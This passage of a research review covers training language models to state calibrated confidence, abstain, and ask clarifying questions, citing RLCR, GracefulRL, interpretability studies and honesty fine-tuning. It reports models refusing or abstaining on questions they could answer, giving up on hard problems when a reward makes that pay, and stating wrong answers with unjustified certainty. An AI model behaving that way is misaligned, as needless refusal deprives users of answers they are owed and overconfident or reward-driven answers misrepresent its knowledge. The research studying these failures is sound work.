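Doubling the Brier penalty breaks the guarantee. Honest reporting then earns 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below one half, so giving up earns more on hard questions. Consistent with this, accuracy fell by more than half on hard questions and by about a sixth on easy ones. The same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero on a set of difficult maths problems.

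Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. Suppose a test keeps the penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer but draws the target, t, at random from the density 2(1 − t), which makes lower targets more likely. The test counts an answer only if the stated confidence, q, is above t. Averaged over all targets, a right answer then scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q², which is exactly the RLCR reward. Training with RLCR is therefore like training for every confidence target at once.

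### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed both relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third, so the model would often have good reason for doubt. The RLCR model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a probability that the answer was right. The researchers tested it on full HotpotQA questions and on six unfamiliar datasets covering general knowledge, maths, science and common sense. They also trained a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to estimate the chance that each answer from the correctness-only model was right.

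| Training | HotpotQA: answers right | HotpotQA: ECE | Unfamiliar data: answers right | Unfamiliar data: ECE | Unfamiliar data: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, correctness-only training lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because the model got more answers right. A model with 63.0% accuracy that always claimed certainty would also have an ECE of 0.37, and the trained model did almost exactly that. On the unfamiliar datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose to 0.46, again the figure for a model that is always certain. The trained model's AUROC of 0.50 was no better than chance.

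But the base model was already badly overconfident. On unfamiliar data, its ECE was 0.40, and correctness-only training added 0.06. Some of that increase may come from a difference in how the researchers measured confidence. They used the original prompt to ask the base model for its confidence, but got the correctness-only model's figure by adding a sentence after its answer. For stated confidence, the main fault of correctness-only training in this experiment was that it left the existing overconfidence in place.

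RLCR nearly matched the correctness-only model's accuracy on HotpotQA and reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03. To test whether the extra analysis explained the improvement, the researchers asked the correctness-only model to write the same kind of analysis, but its ECE fell only to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE was still 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

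The gains only partly carried over to new subjects. An ECE of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question. An average can also hide individual results or make them look better than they are. All the methods got about 90% of CommonsenseQA questions right, so even a model that was always nearly certain looked well calibrated on that dataset.

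Repeating the experiment with two other models gave similar results. After training on HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with correctness-only rewards. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.36. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in both cases.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 maths problems. RLCR reduced ECE on maths from 0.26 to 0.10 and barely changed accuracy (72.7% compared with 72.9%). The model's analyses of its uncertainty were generic, so the researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning before RLCR, using 500 examples with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This variant had the best calibration, with an ECE of 0.08 on maths and 0.18 on unfamiliar data. But its accuracy on unfamiliar data was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for correctness-only training and 50.9% for ordinary RLCR.

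In its responses, the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then entered an unrelated number as its final answer. This suggests that its low accuracy came from how it filled in the answer, not from forgetting what it knew. Adding an instruction not to enter arbitrary numbers for questions unrelated to maths raised accuracy to 49.8%, still slightly below ordinary RLCR.

RLCR doesn't address ambiguity. In the *MasterChef Junior* example, it trains a model to give the American date with 60% confidence, and the model gets no extra reward for mentioning the British one.

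### Whether better calibration costs accuracy

The RLCR proof describes the best possible model, which training may not reach. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained models on maths problems from the same source as Damani and colleagues and found a larger drop in accuracy. On a set of maths tests that included difficult competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B got 56.9% right after correctness-only training and 54.8% after RLCR. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the figures were 59.5% and 52.1%.

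The shape of the reward may explain part of this. Raising the chance of success on a hard problem from 10% to 20% increases the expected reward by 0.1 under correctness-only training, but by only 0.03 under RLCR (0.04 − 0.01). RLCR therefore gives the model less incentive than correctness-only training to improve on problems it usually gets wrong, and more on those it usually gets right.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that accuracy and calibration also interfere with each other during training, because the update that most improves accuracy conflicts with the one that most improves calibration. This is consistent with the RLCR proof, which shows only that the two goals agree at the end point. Ma and colleagues train reasoning and confidence separately, and report the same accuracy as ordinary GRPO with better calibration.

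Lee and Lee keep a joint reward but ask the model for a second number, its confidence that its reasoning is sound. If the answer is right, the reward falls as the two numbers move apart. If the answer is wrong, it falls as confidence in the reasoning rises:

- penalty if right = a × (answer confidence − reasoning confidence)²
- penalty if wrong = b × (reasoning confidence)²

Here a and b set the strength of the penalties added to the RLCR reward. On maths, this recovered most of the lost accuracy in both models. On unfamiliar subjects, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ECE from 0.20 to 0.16.

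With the extra penalties, reporting its true confidence no longer gives a model the highest expected reward. When a and b are both 1 and the answer has a 50% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest at an answer confidence of 40%. Lowering confidence helps a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so this effect may account for some of the improvement, but it would hurt a model that was already calibrated.

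### Rewards that favour caution or smoother targets

Tan and colleagues studied this kind of push systematically, using a series of rewards under which a model still does best by reporting its true confidence, but errors in one direction lower its expected reward more than errors in the other. With RLCR, a model whose true chance of being right is 50% loses 0.04 in expected reward by reporting either 30% or 70%. A reward at the cautious end of their range gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the reported confidence. Under that reward, the same model loses about 0.055 by reporting 70% and about 0.032 by reporting 30%.

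These differences mattered in practice, although they wouldn't if training always reached the best policy. Across three models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, overconfidence tended to decrease as the rewards became more cautious, and it was highest after correctness-only training. The exception was Qwen3 4B on hard maths, where many badly formatted responses distorted the results. Caution could also reduce accuracy. On the easier problems in the same maths dataset, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was 33% accurate after training with the most cautious reward, compared with 53% after correctness-only training.

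In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) based the model's reward on how close its stated uncertainty came to an estimated chance of error. They used this estimate instead of the correctness of a single answer because a right-or-wrong result provides only a crude signal about a probability such as 30%. To make the estimate, they sampled several answers to each question and measured how much their meanings varied, using a form of entropy. They then used questions with known answers to convert this measure into a chance of error. The model's answers stayed fixed during training, so the training couldn't reduce their accuracy.

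On general-knowledge questions, the resulting ECE was 0.072, compared with 0.157 for a reward based on the Brier score. On GSM8K, which the model hadn't trained on, the figures were 0.032 and 0.333. The two methods were about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the gain came from confidence levels that better matched accuracy. The comparison used one 7-billion-parameter model and a reward for calibration alone, so it isn't a direct test against RLCR. The method also relies on variation between a model's answers, so it underestimates the chance of error when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

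Two September 2026 papers describe obstacles in the training process itself. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that a model that starts out giving nearly the same confidence every time rarely tries other values, so it has little chance to learn which ones earn more reward. Supervised fine-tuning on a wider spread of confidence levels beforehand improved the results. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* points out that a confidence figure the model writes as text is partly random, which adds noise to training. Its method replaces the written figure with a number calculated directly from the model, which training can adjust without sampling.

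### Rewards for abstaining

A simpler reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a value in between, c, for an abstention. A model should then abstain whenever its chance of being right is below c. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why training with this reward often fails to produce that behavior. If c is 0.4 and an untrained model succeeds 20% of the time, abstaining earns a higher average reward than trying, so the model abstains more. Once nearly all the responses in a group are abstentions, which all earn the same reward, training does almost nothing to move the model back toward solving problems. In a maze task with an easy safe exit, a small network learned to always take the exit at every value of c from 0.3 upward, and never to take it at 0.1.

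Their alternative, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity for each question:

(1 − c) × log P(right) + c × log(1 − P(wrong))

The first term falls without limit as the chance of a right answer approaches zero, so a model that always abstains still has a strong incentive to try. The drawback is that the model never abstains completely. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, and p is below c, the formula is highest when the model attempts the question (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time. At c = 0.8 and p = 0.1, that is about 22%.

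Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters at five values of c, with a phrase in each prompt indicating how cautious to be. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by 3.1 percentage points. The models also got more answers right at a given error rate than RLCR models that withheld answers below a confidence threshold. Unlike this method, RLCR gives users a probability for each answer.

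### Shorter reasoning and abstention

Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models often noticed missing information in the first quarter of their reasoning, then carried on anyway. Their reward, called SURE, penalises whatever comes after that point. If the reasoning has n sentences and the first mention of missing information is in sentence k, then

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correctness − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

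where a justified abstention counts as correct. A model that notices the gap in sentence 10 and abstains after 40 sentences earns 0.625. If it abstains after 12 sentences, it earns about 0.92.

The researchers trained three models with about 4 billion parameters each and one with 8 billion. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 percentage points. Simply penalizing length also improved abstention but reduced accuracy by about 9 points, so it matters which part of the reasoning the model cuts.

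Shorter reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because a control with no reward for brevity also improved abstention. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and the control's reward counted abstaining on them as correct. A reward of 1 or 0 therefore doesn't have to discourage abstention, though it does when every training question has an answer and abstaining can't earn the 1. The same model judged abstentions during training and in the final test, so some of the improvement could come from learning what that judge accepts. The judge also treated "I don't know", a hedge and a clarifying question alike, so the reward didn't encourage the models to choose the one that would help the user most.

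## What models represent about their own uncertainty, and what fine-tuning adds

A model that states a wrong answer firmly may have no internal sign that the answer is doubtful, or it may have one that doesn't affect what it writes. Developers can teach the model to report a sign that already exists, but without one the model can at best learn which kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found early evidence that Anthropic's base models, with 0.8 billion to 52 billion parameters, could estimate whether their own answers were right. They showed each model one of its answers, asked whether it was true or false, and took the token probability of "true" as the model's confidence. Without examples in the prompt, this probability usually stayed near 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated,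 and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. Showing the model five of its own answers to the same question improved its judgement further, especially when the answers were short.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested models after RLHF. The token probabilities looked badly calibrated, but a single adjustment largely fixed them on three tests. It raises every probability to the power 1/2.5 and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a 95% to 5% split between two options becomes about 76% to 24%. Because the adjustment uses no information about any particular question, RLHF must have exaggerated the differences between probabilities without erasing what they indicated. The researchers warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that this adjustment can't undo.

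### Predicting success before answering

Kadavath and colleagues then trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right and 10 were wrong, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the best prediction was a two-thirds chance of being right. The model gave its prediction through a small extra output added to the network, not in words.

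The predictions were very well calibrated on trivia questions like those in the training data. The table shows how well the 52-billion-parameter model did on other tasks after training on trivia alone and after training on every task except GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, wider training | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, wider training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
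| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

A model trained only on trivia could partly tell which problems it would solve in other subjects, but its confidence levels were often far off. On story completion, it predicted that it would fail almost every time, and its Brier score of 0.43 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always reporting 50%. Training on a wider range of data helped even on GSM8K, which neither version had trained on, but on that dataset the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

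The predictions did respond to information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model predicted an 18% chance of answering correctly. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the figure rose to 78%, although the training had included no such articles.

A prediction like this could still reflect how hard a question is for any model. To check, the researchers compared two models of the same size, A and B, that had learned from different text. A's average prediction was 46% on the 650 trivia questions that only A got right and 41% on the 826 that only B got right. B's average was 41% on the first set and 48% on the second. Each model therefore had some information about its own knowledge, but only enough to move the prediction by 5 to 7 percentage points. The researchers also trained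 each model to predict the other's results. B predicted A's successes as well as A did, while A was somewhat worse than B at predicting B's, so much of what the models had learned about their own successes could also be learned by another model.

### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

Other researchers have looked for signs of uncertainty inside the network. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which changes from layer to layer. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers, often called features, that correspond to a concept, then strengthen or weaken these patterns to see whether the output changes.

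In 2025, researchers used this approach to trace how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku comes to answer some questions and decline others. When they asked which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model, it responded with an apology and a statement that it had no record of him. This response came from a group of "can't answer" features, which are active by default for any prompt in the chat format and are strengthened by features for unfamiliar names. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

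Interventions supported this account. Strengthening the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and most interventions worked only when they were much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the account is incomplete. *Do I Know This Entity?* had earlier found similar patterns that indicate whether a model recognises an entity such as an athlete or a film.

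The default refusal can fail because it depends on whether a name is familiar, and a model may recognise a name without having the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked the same question about a less well-known researcher.

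Post-training seems to have tied this refusal to the assistant role. When the same model was given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, it continued with "Pickleball".

### Expressed doubt as a direction

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, studied how doubtful a model sounds, whatever the question is about. They had versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer factual questions, and another model scored how much doubt each answer expressed. They averaged the activations for the questions that drew the most doubtful answers, did the same for those that drew the firmest answers, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, after scaling, is a direction that represents expressed doubt. They could then change an activation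 by adding a multiple of it:

new activation = old activation + α × direction

In all three models, a positive α made the answers more doubtful and a negative α made them firmer. A direction calculated from one set of questions also worked on two other sets.

The doubt a model expressed was only loosely related to how much its answers varied in meaning when it was asked the same question repeatedly. For the Llama model, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but only 0.05 on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things. The researchers therefore flagged questions the model was likely to get wrong and added the direction when it answered them. The more the variation exceeded the expressed doubt, the more strongly they added it. The table gives averages over three sets of questions and includes a larger Llama model.

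| Model | Firm wrong answers, before and after | Right answers, before and after | Refusals, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

Some of the firm wrong answers became hedged answers, and others became refusals. Right answers fell by only 1 or 2 percentage points, but the models gave between 14 and 30 fewer right answers for every 100 additional refusals.

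A control on Llama 3.1 8B replaced the direction with random ones of the same strength. On NQ-Open, the set of Google queries, firm wrong answers fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with random directions and to 26.2% with the real one. The difference was much smaller on TriviaQA, where the rate fell from 23.3% to 20.1% with random directions and to 19.0% with the real one.

Measuring variation requires sampling several answers, but Ji and colleagues could partly predict it from activations at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. They used probes, which are simple formulas fitted to activations. Probes for variation and for expressed doubt together predicted Llama's wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.74 on TriviaQA and 0.75 on PopQA, but only 0.57 on NQ-Open.

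### Components that raise stated confidence

If a model represents its own uncertainty, something must prevent that from lowering the confidence it states. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts of the network that produce high confidence ratings. Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B answered questions from PopQA, NQ-Open and MMLU, then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. To measure each model's tendency toward high ratings, the researchers took the scores it gave to possible ratings just before it wrote one, and compared the scores for 70 to 99 with those for 0 to 30.

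The researchers took questions the model had got wrong and replaced its answer in the conversation with the right one, leaving the rest unchanged. They used the cases where this sharply reduced the preference for high ratings to trace what had produced the original rating. Most of the effect came from a small group of components, mainly in the middle and later layers, and these were largely the same on all three tests. On the two tests where they checked this, removing 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference.

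The researchers then changed the output of the ten most important components while the model was writing its rating. They subtracted part of the difference between the components' average output with the original wrong answer and their average output with the replacement.

| Model | ECE on PopQA, before and after | ECE on NQ-Open, before and after | ECE on MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
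| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.49 → 0.11 | 0.55 → 0.10 | 0.28 → 0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.57 → 0.02 | 0.51 → 0.09 | 0.17 → 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 → 0.07 | 0.63 → 0.11 | Not tested |

These figures come from the best of several intervention strengths tried on the same questions, so a strength fixed in advance might do less well. The researchers measured ECE and Brier scores but not AUROC, and lowering all of an overconfident model's ratings would improve both scores. Platt scaling, a standard statistical correction that learns from labelled answers how to convert ratings into probabilities, gave a lower ECE in all four comparisons. The intervention is therefore more useful as evidence about where high ratings come from than as a way to correct them.

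Zhao and colleagues further tested these components in Qwen2.5 3B, using questions from PopQA. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model answered "architect", but the right answer was "politician". The researchers substituted "politician", another wrong occupation ("priest") and an unrelated phrase ("board game"). Over many questions, the preference for high ratings fell by 8.5 points with the right answer, 7.7 with a plausible wrong one and 8.7 with an unrelated phrase. The researchers conclude that the components support whatever answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is true. These components were also mostly different from those that retrieved the answer.

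Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, compared three ways of expressing doubt in one model, Qwen3 4B, with its written reasoning switched off. They used short stories in which the evidence either settles a question or leaves it open. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. It must be in the blue box if the story rules out the other two, but only might be if the story rules out just the white one. In the open cases, the model was wrongly certain 14% of the time in its wording, 27% of the time when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% of the time when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

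The model seemed to default to certainty. Features active in both kinds of story produced the firm wording, and a small group of dedicated features had to override them to produce "might" or "could". When the researchers suppressed the 20 most important of these uncertainty features, correct expressions of doubt fell from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the 20 most important certainty features left firm answers unchanged.

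Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected errors in wording far more often than the other two kinds of error. Raising the features to at least 2.5 times their normal activity corrected 32 of 34 errors in wording. Raising them to three times normal turned 30 of 82 unjustified answers into "I don't know" but corrected only 1 of 241 confidence ratings. In the rating cases, the model already gave the top rating an average probability of 95%, so the added doubt could hardly change the rating. The researchers intervened only on known errors, so these results don't show how many justified answers the same change would make doubtful.

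Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to answer by default and Qwen3 4B expressed certainty, but the Haiku study tested whether the model recognised a name, while the Qwen3 study tested whether it could draw a conclusion from evidence in the prompt. The Qwen3 results and the work of Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model's wording and its numerical ratings depend on partly separate mechanisms. When Mazzaccara and colleagues strengthened features that control the wording, the ratings barely changed. Zhao and colleagues changed the ratings a great deal by intervening where the model produces the number. Training a model to hedge may therefore do little to change the percentages it reports.

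### Training a model to admit what it doesn't know

Interventions on activations have to run every time a model answers, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself. The obvious approach is to train the model to say "I don't know" when it lacks an answer. But models differ in which questions they can answer, so the same training example could teach one model to be honest and another to withhold answers it could give.

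Two methods first released in 2023, R-Tuning and Alignment for Honesty, solve this by labelling questions according to the model's own answers. In R-Tuning, the model first answers each training question and a program checks the result. The model then trains on the reference answer followed by "I am sure" if its own answer was right, or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. Alignment for Honesty samples several answers to each question and, in its simplest version, trains the model to say it doesn't know if too few are right. Kim and colleagues later applied the same principle to ambiguity, labelling questions by how ambiguous they are to the model being trained.

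Both methods made models better at declining questions they would have got wrong, and R-Tuning's models kept some of this ability on tasks outside their training. But the models also declined some questions they could have answered. Alignment for Honesty measures both effects. Its prudence score is the share of questions the model couldn't answer before training that it now declines, and its over-conservativeness score is the same share for questions it could answer before training. The honesty score is the average of prudence and 1 minus over-conservativeness.

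Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. After training, it declines to answer 28 of the 40 it used to get wrong and 9 of the 60 it used to get right. Its prudence is 70%, its over-conservativeness is 15%, and its honesty score is (0.70 + 0.85) ÷ 2, or 0.775. If its other answers stay the same, users get 12 wrong answers instead of 40, and 51 right ones instead of 60. A model that always declines or never declines scores 0.5.

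The accuracy cutoff below which a question is labelled unknown affects this trade-off. If a model gets a question right 3 times out of 10, a low cutoff trains it to answer and a high one trains it to decline. Either label loses the information that the model has about a 30% chance of being right. Kadavath and colleagues kept this information by including copies of such a question with both labels.

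A model can also understate or overstate what it knows. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as a brown, fibrous type of coal, but claimed not to know when "Do you know the answer?" came before the question. On another question, the model admitted ignorance when asked directly but invented a detailed answer when the prompt asked whether it knew. After training, it responded consistently to both forms of each question. These are single examples, but the lignite case shows that a refusal doesn't prove the model lacks the answer.

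### What ten models learned about their own accuracy

A model that gets better at predicting its own success might have learned to detect its mistakes, or it might have found something that usually accompanies success. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, 2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities. They trained ten small open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. Some versions of the questions had four options and others had ten. The models answered without written reasoning, and the researchers defined accuracy on a question as the probability a model assigned to the right option.

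The researchers tested the models on whole topics kept out of training, such as philosophy and ophthalmology. Before training, they asked each model to state its percentage chance of getting a question right. These figures had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy, so they were almost useless. After training, the average correlation was 0.73, and it had risen for every model on every set of questions.

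The first of these correlations is for a percentage that the untrained model wrote, and the second is for a number that a trained probe calculated from the model's activations, so comparing them can't show how much of the improvement came from training and how much from using activations instead of the model's words. The researchers had no better baseline, because an untrained probe gives arbitrary numbers. The training also left the adapted models unable to answer questions, so a working system would need the original model to answer and the adapted one to predict the original's accuracy.

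Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with accuracy and with consistency, which measures how strongly a model favours one option, whether or not it is the right one:

consistency = 1 − entropy of the option probabilities ÷ log(number of options)

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. Consistency is 1 if a model always picks the same option and 0 if it picks all of them equally often.

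Suppose a model answers a four-option question and gives one wrong option a probability of 95%. The other three options, including the right one, share the remaining 5% equally. The entropy is 0.253 and log(4) is 1.386, so consistency is 1 − 0.253 ÷ 1.386, or 0.82. The table compares this case with three others.

| How the model divides its probability | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on the right option, the rest shared equally | 95% | 0.82 |
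| 95% on a wrong option, the rest shared equally | 1.7% | 0.82 |
| 50% on the right option, 50% on a wrong one | 50% | 0.50 |
| 25% on each option | 25% | 0 |

Confidence based on consistency is useful in the last two cases, because it falls when the model's answers vary. But it can't distinguish the first two. Confidence of 82% in both would be about right in one and far too high in the other. Asking again wouldn't reveal the error, since about 19 out of 20 answers would be the same wrong one.

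The trained models often behaved this way. After Qwen3.5 9B was trained on medical questions, its confidence on new medical topics correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The model was highly confident on many questions it almost always got wrong. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing, even though it scored lower than that on many questions because it kept choosing the same wrong option.

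Arithmetic gave the opposite result. The same model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The held-out topic was easy multiplication, very similar to the easy addition and harder multiplication in the training data. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on academic or medical questions, their confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For models trained on academic or medical questions, confidence followed consistency more closely on every test, including arithmetic.

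The same pattern appeared for individual questions. The researchers measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was in meaning from the nearest training questions. Confidence tended to be nearer to accuracy on close questions and nearer to consistency on distant ones. The models learned to follow consistency early in training and learned their accuracy on particular questions later. On academic and medical subjects, what they learned about accuracy didn't carry over to new topics.

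Consistency might have been easy to learn because the probe was at the end of the network, where the model is about to produce its option probabilities. To rule this out, Yax and colleagues repeated the experiment with the probe in the middle. The correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but confidence still followed consistency. The closer match to accuracy on arithmetic mostly disappeared.

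These results help explain why the models Kadavath and colleagues tested earlier also predicted their own success well on familiar tasks but less reliably on others. A model can learn its own success rate on familiar topics much as an outside observer could, which would explain why model B predicted model A's results as well as A did. RLCR, which rewards accurate stated confidence, also improved calibration less on unfamiliar subjects, which may be partly because models rely on consistency.

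Consistency is still a useful signal, because a model that is often right will usually be right when it strongly favours one answer. It fails on errors the model has learned firmly, such as a misconception repeated throughout its training text. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable from the model's internal signals, since a learned falsehood can produce the same signal as a learned fact. They tested only small models on multiple-choice questions, and written reasoning might expose some of these errors by revealing a contradiction. Detecting the rest would require outside evidence, such as a search result.

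## Why models answer ambiguous questions instead of asking

If a model can correctly give both air dates of *MasterChef Junior*, accurate confidence in those facts won't prompt it to ask which programme the user means. Most models rarely ask. When Su and Cardie gave ten models 575 ambiguous questions, the model that asked most often included a clarifying question in 4.9% of its replies. Most proposed explanations attribute this to training, but a model may also fail to detect that a question has another reading.

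### Training on single replies

If nearly all the examples in supervised fine-tuning pair a question with an answer, the model learns to answer rather than ask. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) suggests that clear requests may be over-represented in fine-tuning data, but does not measure this.

Two other results make the explanation plausible. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3 models after each stage of training and found that the models abstained much less often on questions with missing information after supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues showed that training on different examples can make a model ask for clarification. They trained three base models on a mixture of roughly 20,000 direct answers and 8,000 clarifying questions. Llama 2 then asked for clarification about 12% of the time, Llama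 3 40% and Gemma 43%. They did not vary the mixture, so the result doesn't show how many clarifying questions the training data needs.

Preference training adds a different problem because annotators usually compare possible next replies without seeing how the conversation would continue. A clarifying question improves only the reply that comes after the user's answer, so annotators don't see its benefit. Zhang and colleagues speculate that annotators therefore prefer a complete answer that assumes one reading of the question.

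Suppose ten annotators compare a reply that gives the American air date with one that asks which country the user means. Six have the American programme in mind and four the British one. The six choose the direct answer because it gives the date they wanted, so it wins even if the other four all choose the question. If the annotators could answer the question and see the date that followed, they would see that asking gets all ten the date they wanted, while the direct answer does so for only six.

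Herlihy and colleagues describe the same problem as a mismatch between two goals. RLHF looks for the way of replying that maximises

average usefulness of one reply, over annotators and their requests

whereas a good assistant would maximise

average usefulness of the whole conversation, over users and their requests.

The goals differ in how much of the conversation counts and in who judges it. Annotators may not be able to tell what a user wanted. Earlier research that Herlihy and colleagues cite also found that annotators prefer longer replies than users do. A long reply that covers every possibility may look thorough to an annotator, but the user has to search it for the relevant part.

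Herlihy and colleagues measured how clarifying questions affect results over two turns by having GPT-4 recommend films to simulated users. Each user had up to four requirements but mentioned only some of them at first. The score was the share of requirements that the recommended films met. A clarifying question scored zero in the first turn because it recommended no films. By the second turn, asking had led to better recommendations than answering immediately, especially when the first request mentioned at most one requirement. Training that scored only the first reply would therefore discourage asking. The simulated users always cooperated, but real ones might ignore the question or leave.

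There is less direct evidence that ratings of single replies caused the habit in real assistants. Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing this. They started with models that already asked clarifying questions, ranked those questions with Starling, a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, and then trained the models on the rankings. The table shows how closely the final answers matched the ones simulated users wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100.

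| Model | Before training on the rankings | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 |

Ranking the questions by the answers they led to helped all three models more, so a reward model trained on single replies seems to be bad at predicting which question will be useful. But Starling only compared clarifying questions with each other, so the experiment doesn't show that it would rank a direct answer above a question. That ranking is plausible, because other reward models give low scores to hedged answers.

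### Readings the model doesn't know

A model can't ask about an interpretation it is unaware of, which is why Kim and colleagues define perceived ambiguity by what a particular model knows. Su and Cardie's results suggest that gaps in knowledge are common. They asked each model the more specific versions of every ambiguous question, and the best model answered all the versions correctly for only 21.6% of the questions. The failures overstate how often models are unaware of an interpretation, because a model may know that there are three films of *Annie* without remembering who starred in each.

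Zhang and colleagues suspected that models and people find different questions ambiguous. They built one set of training examples from readings that human annotators had listed and another from the different answers Llama 2 gave when they sampled it repeatedly. Llama 2 scored 28.3 when trained on the examples built from its own answers and 25.9 when trained on those built from the human readings. Llama 3 and Gemma also scored higher with the examples from Llama 2's answers, but only by 1.5 and 0.6 points. Examples of ambiguity may therefore work best when they come from the model being trained.

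Models also detect some kinds of ambiguity more readily than others. For questions that models had correctly classified as ambiguous, Su and Cardie compared the models' explanations of the ambiguity with people's. The models' explanations cited shared names more often and unclear scope less often. A model may identify that "Ben Stone" could be several characters but miss the unclear scope of the question about fighting in the First World War.

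### Whether models recognise ambiguity but don't mention it

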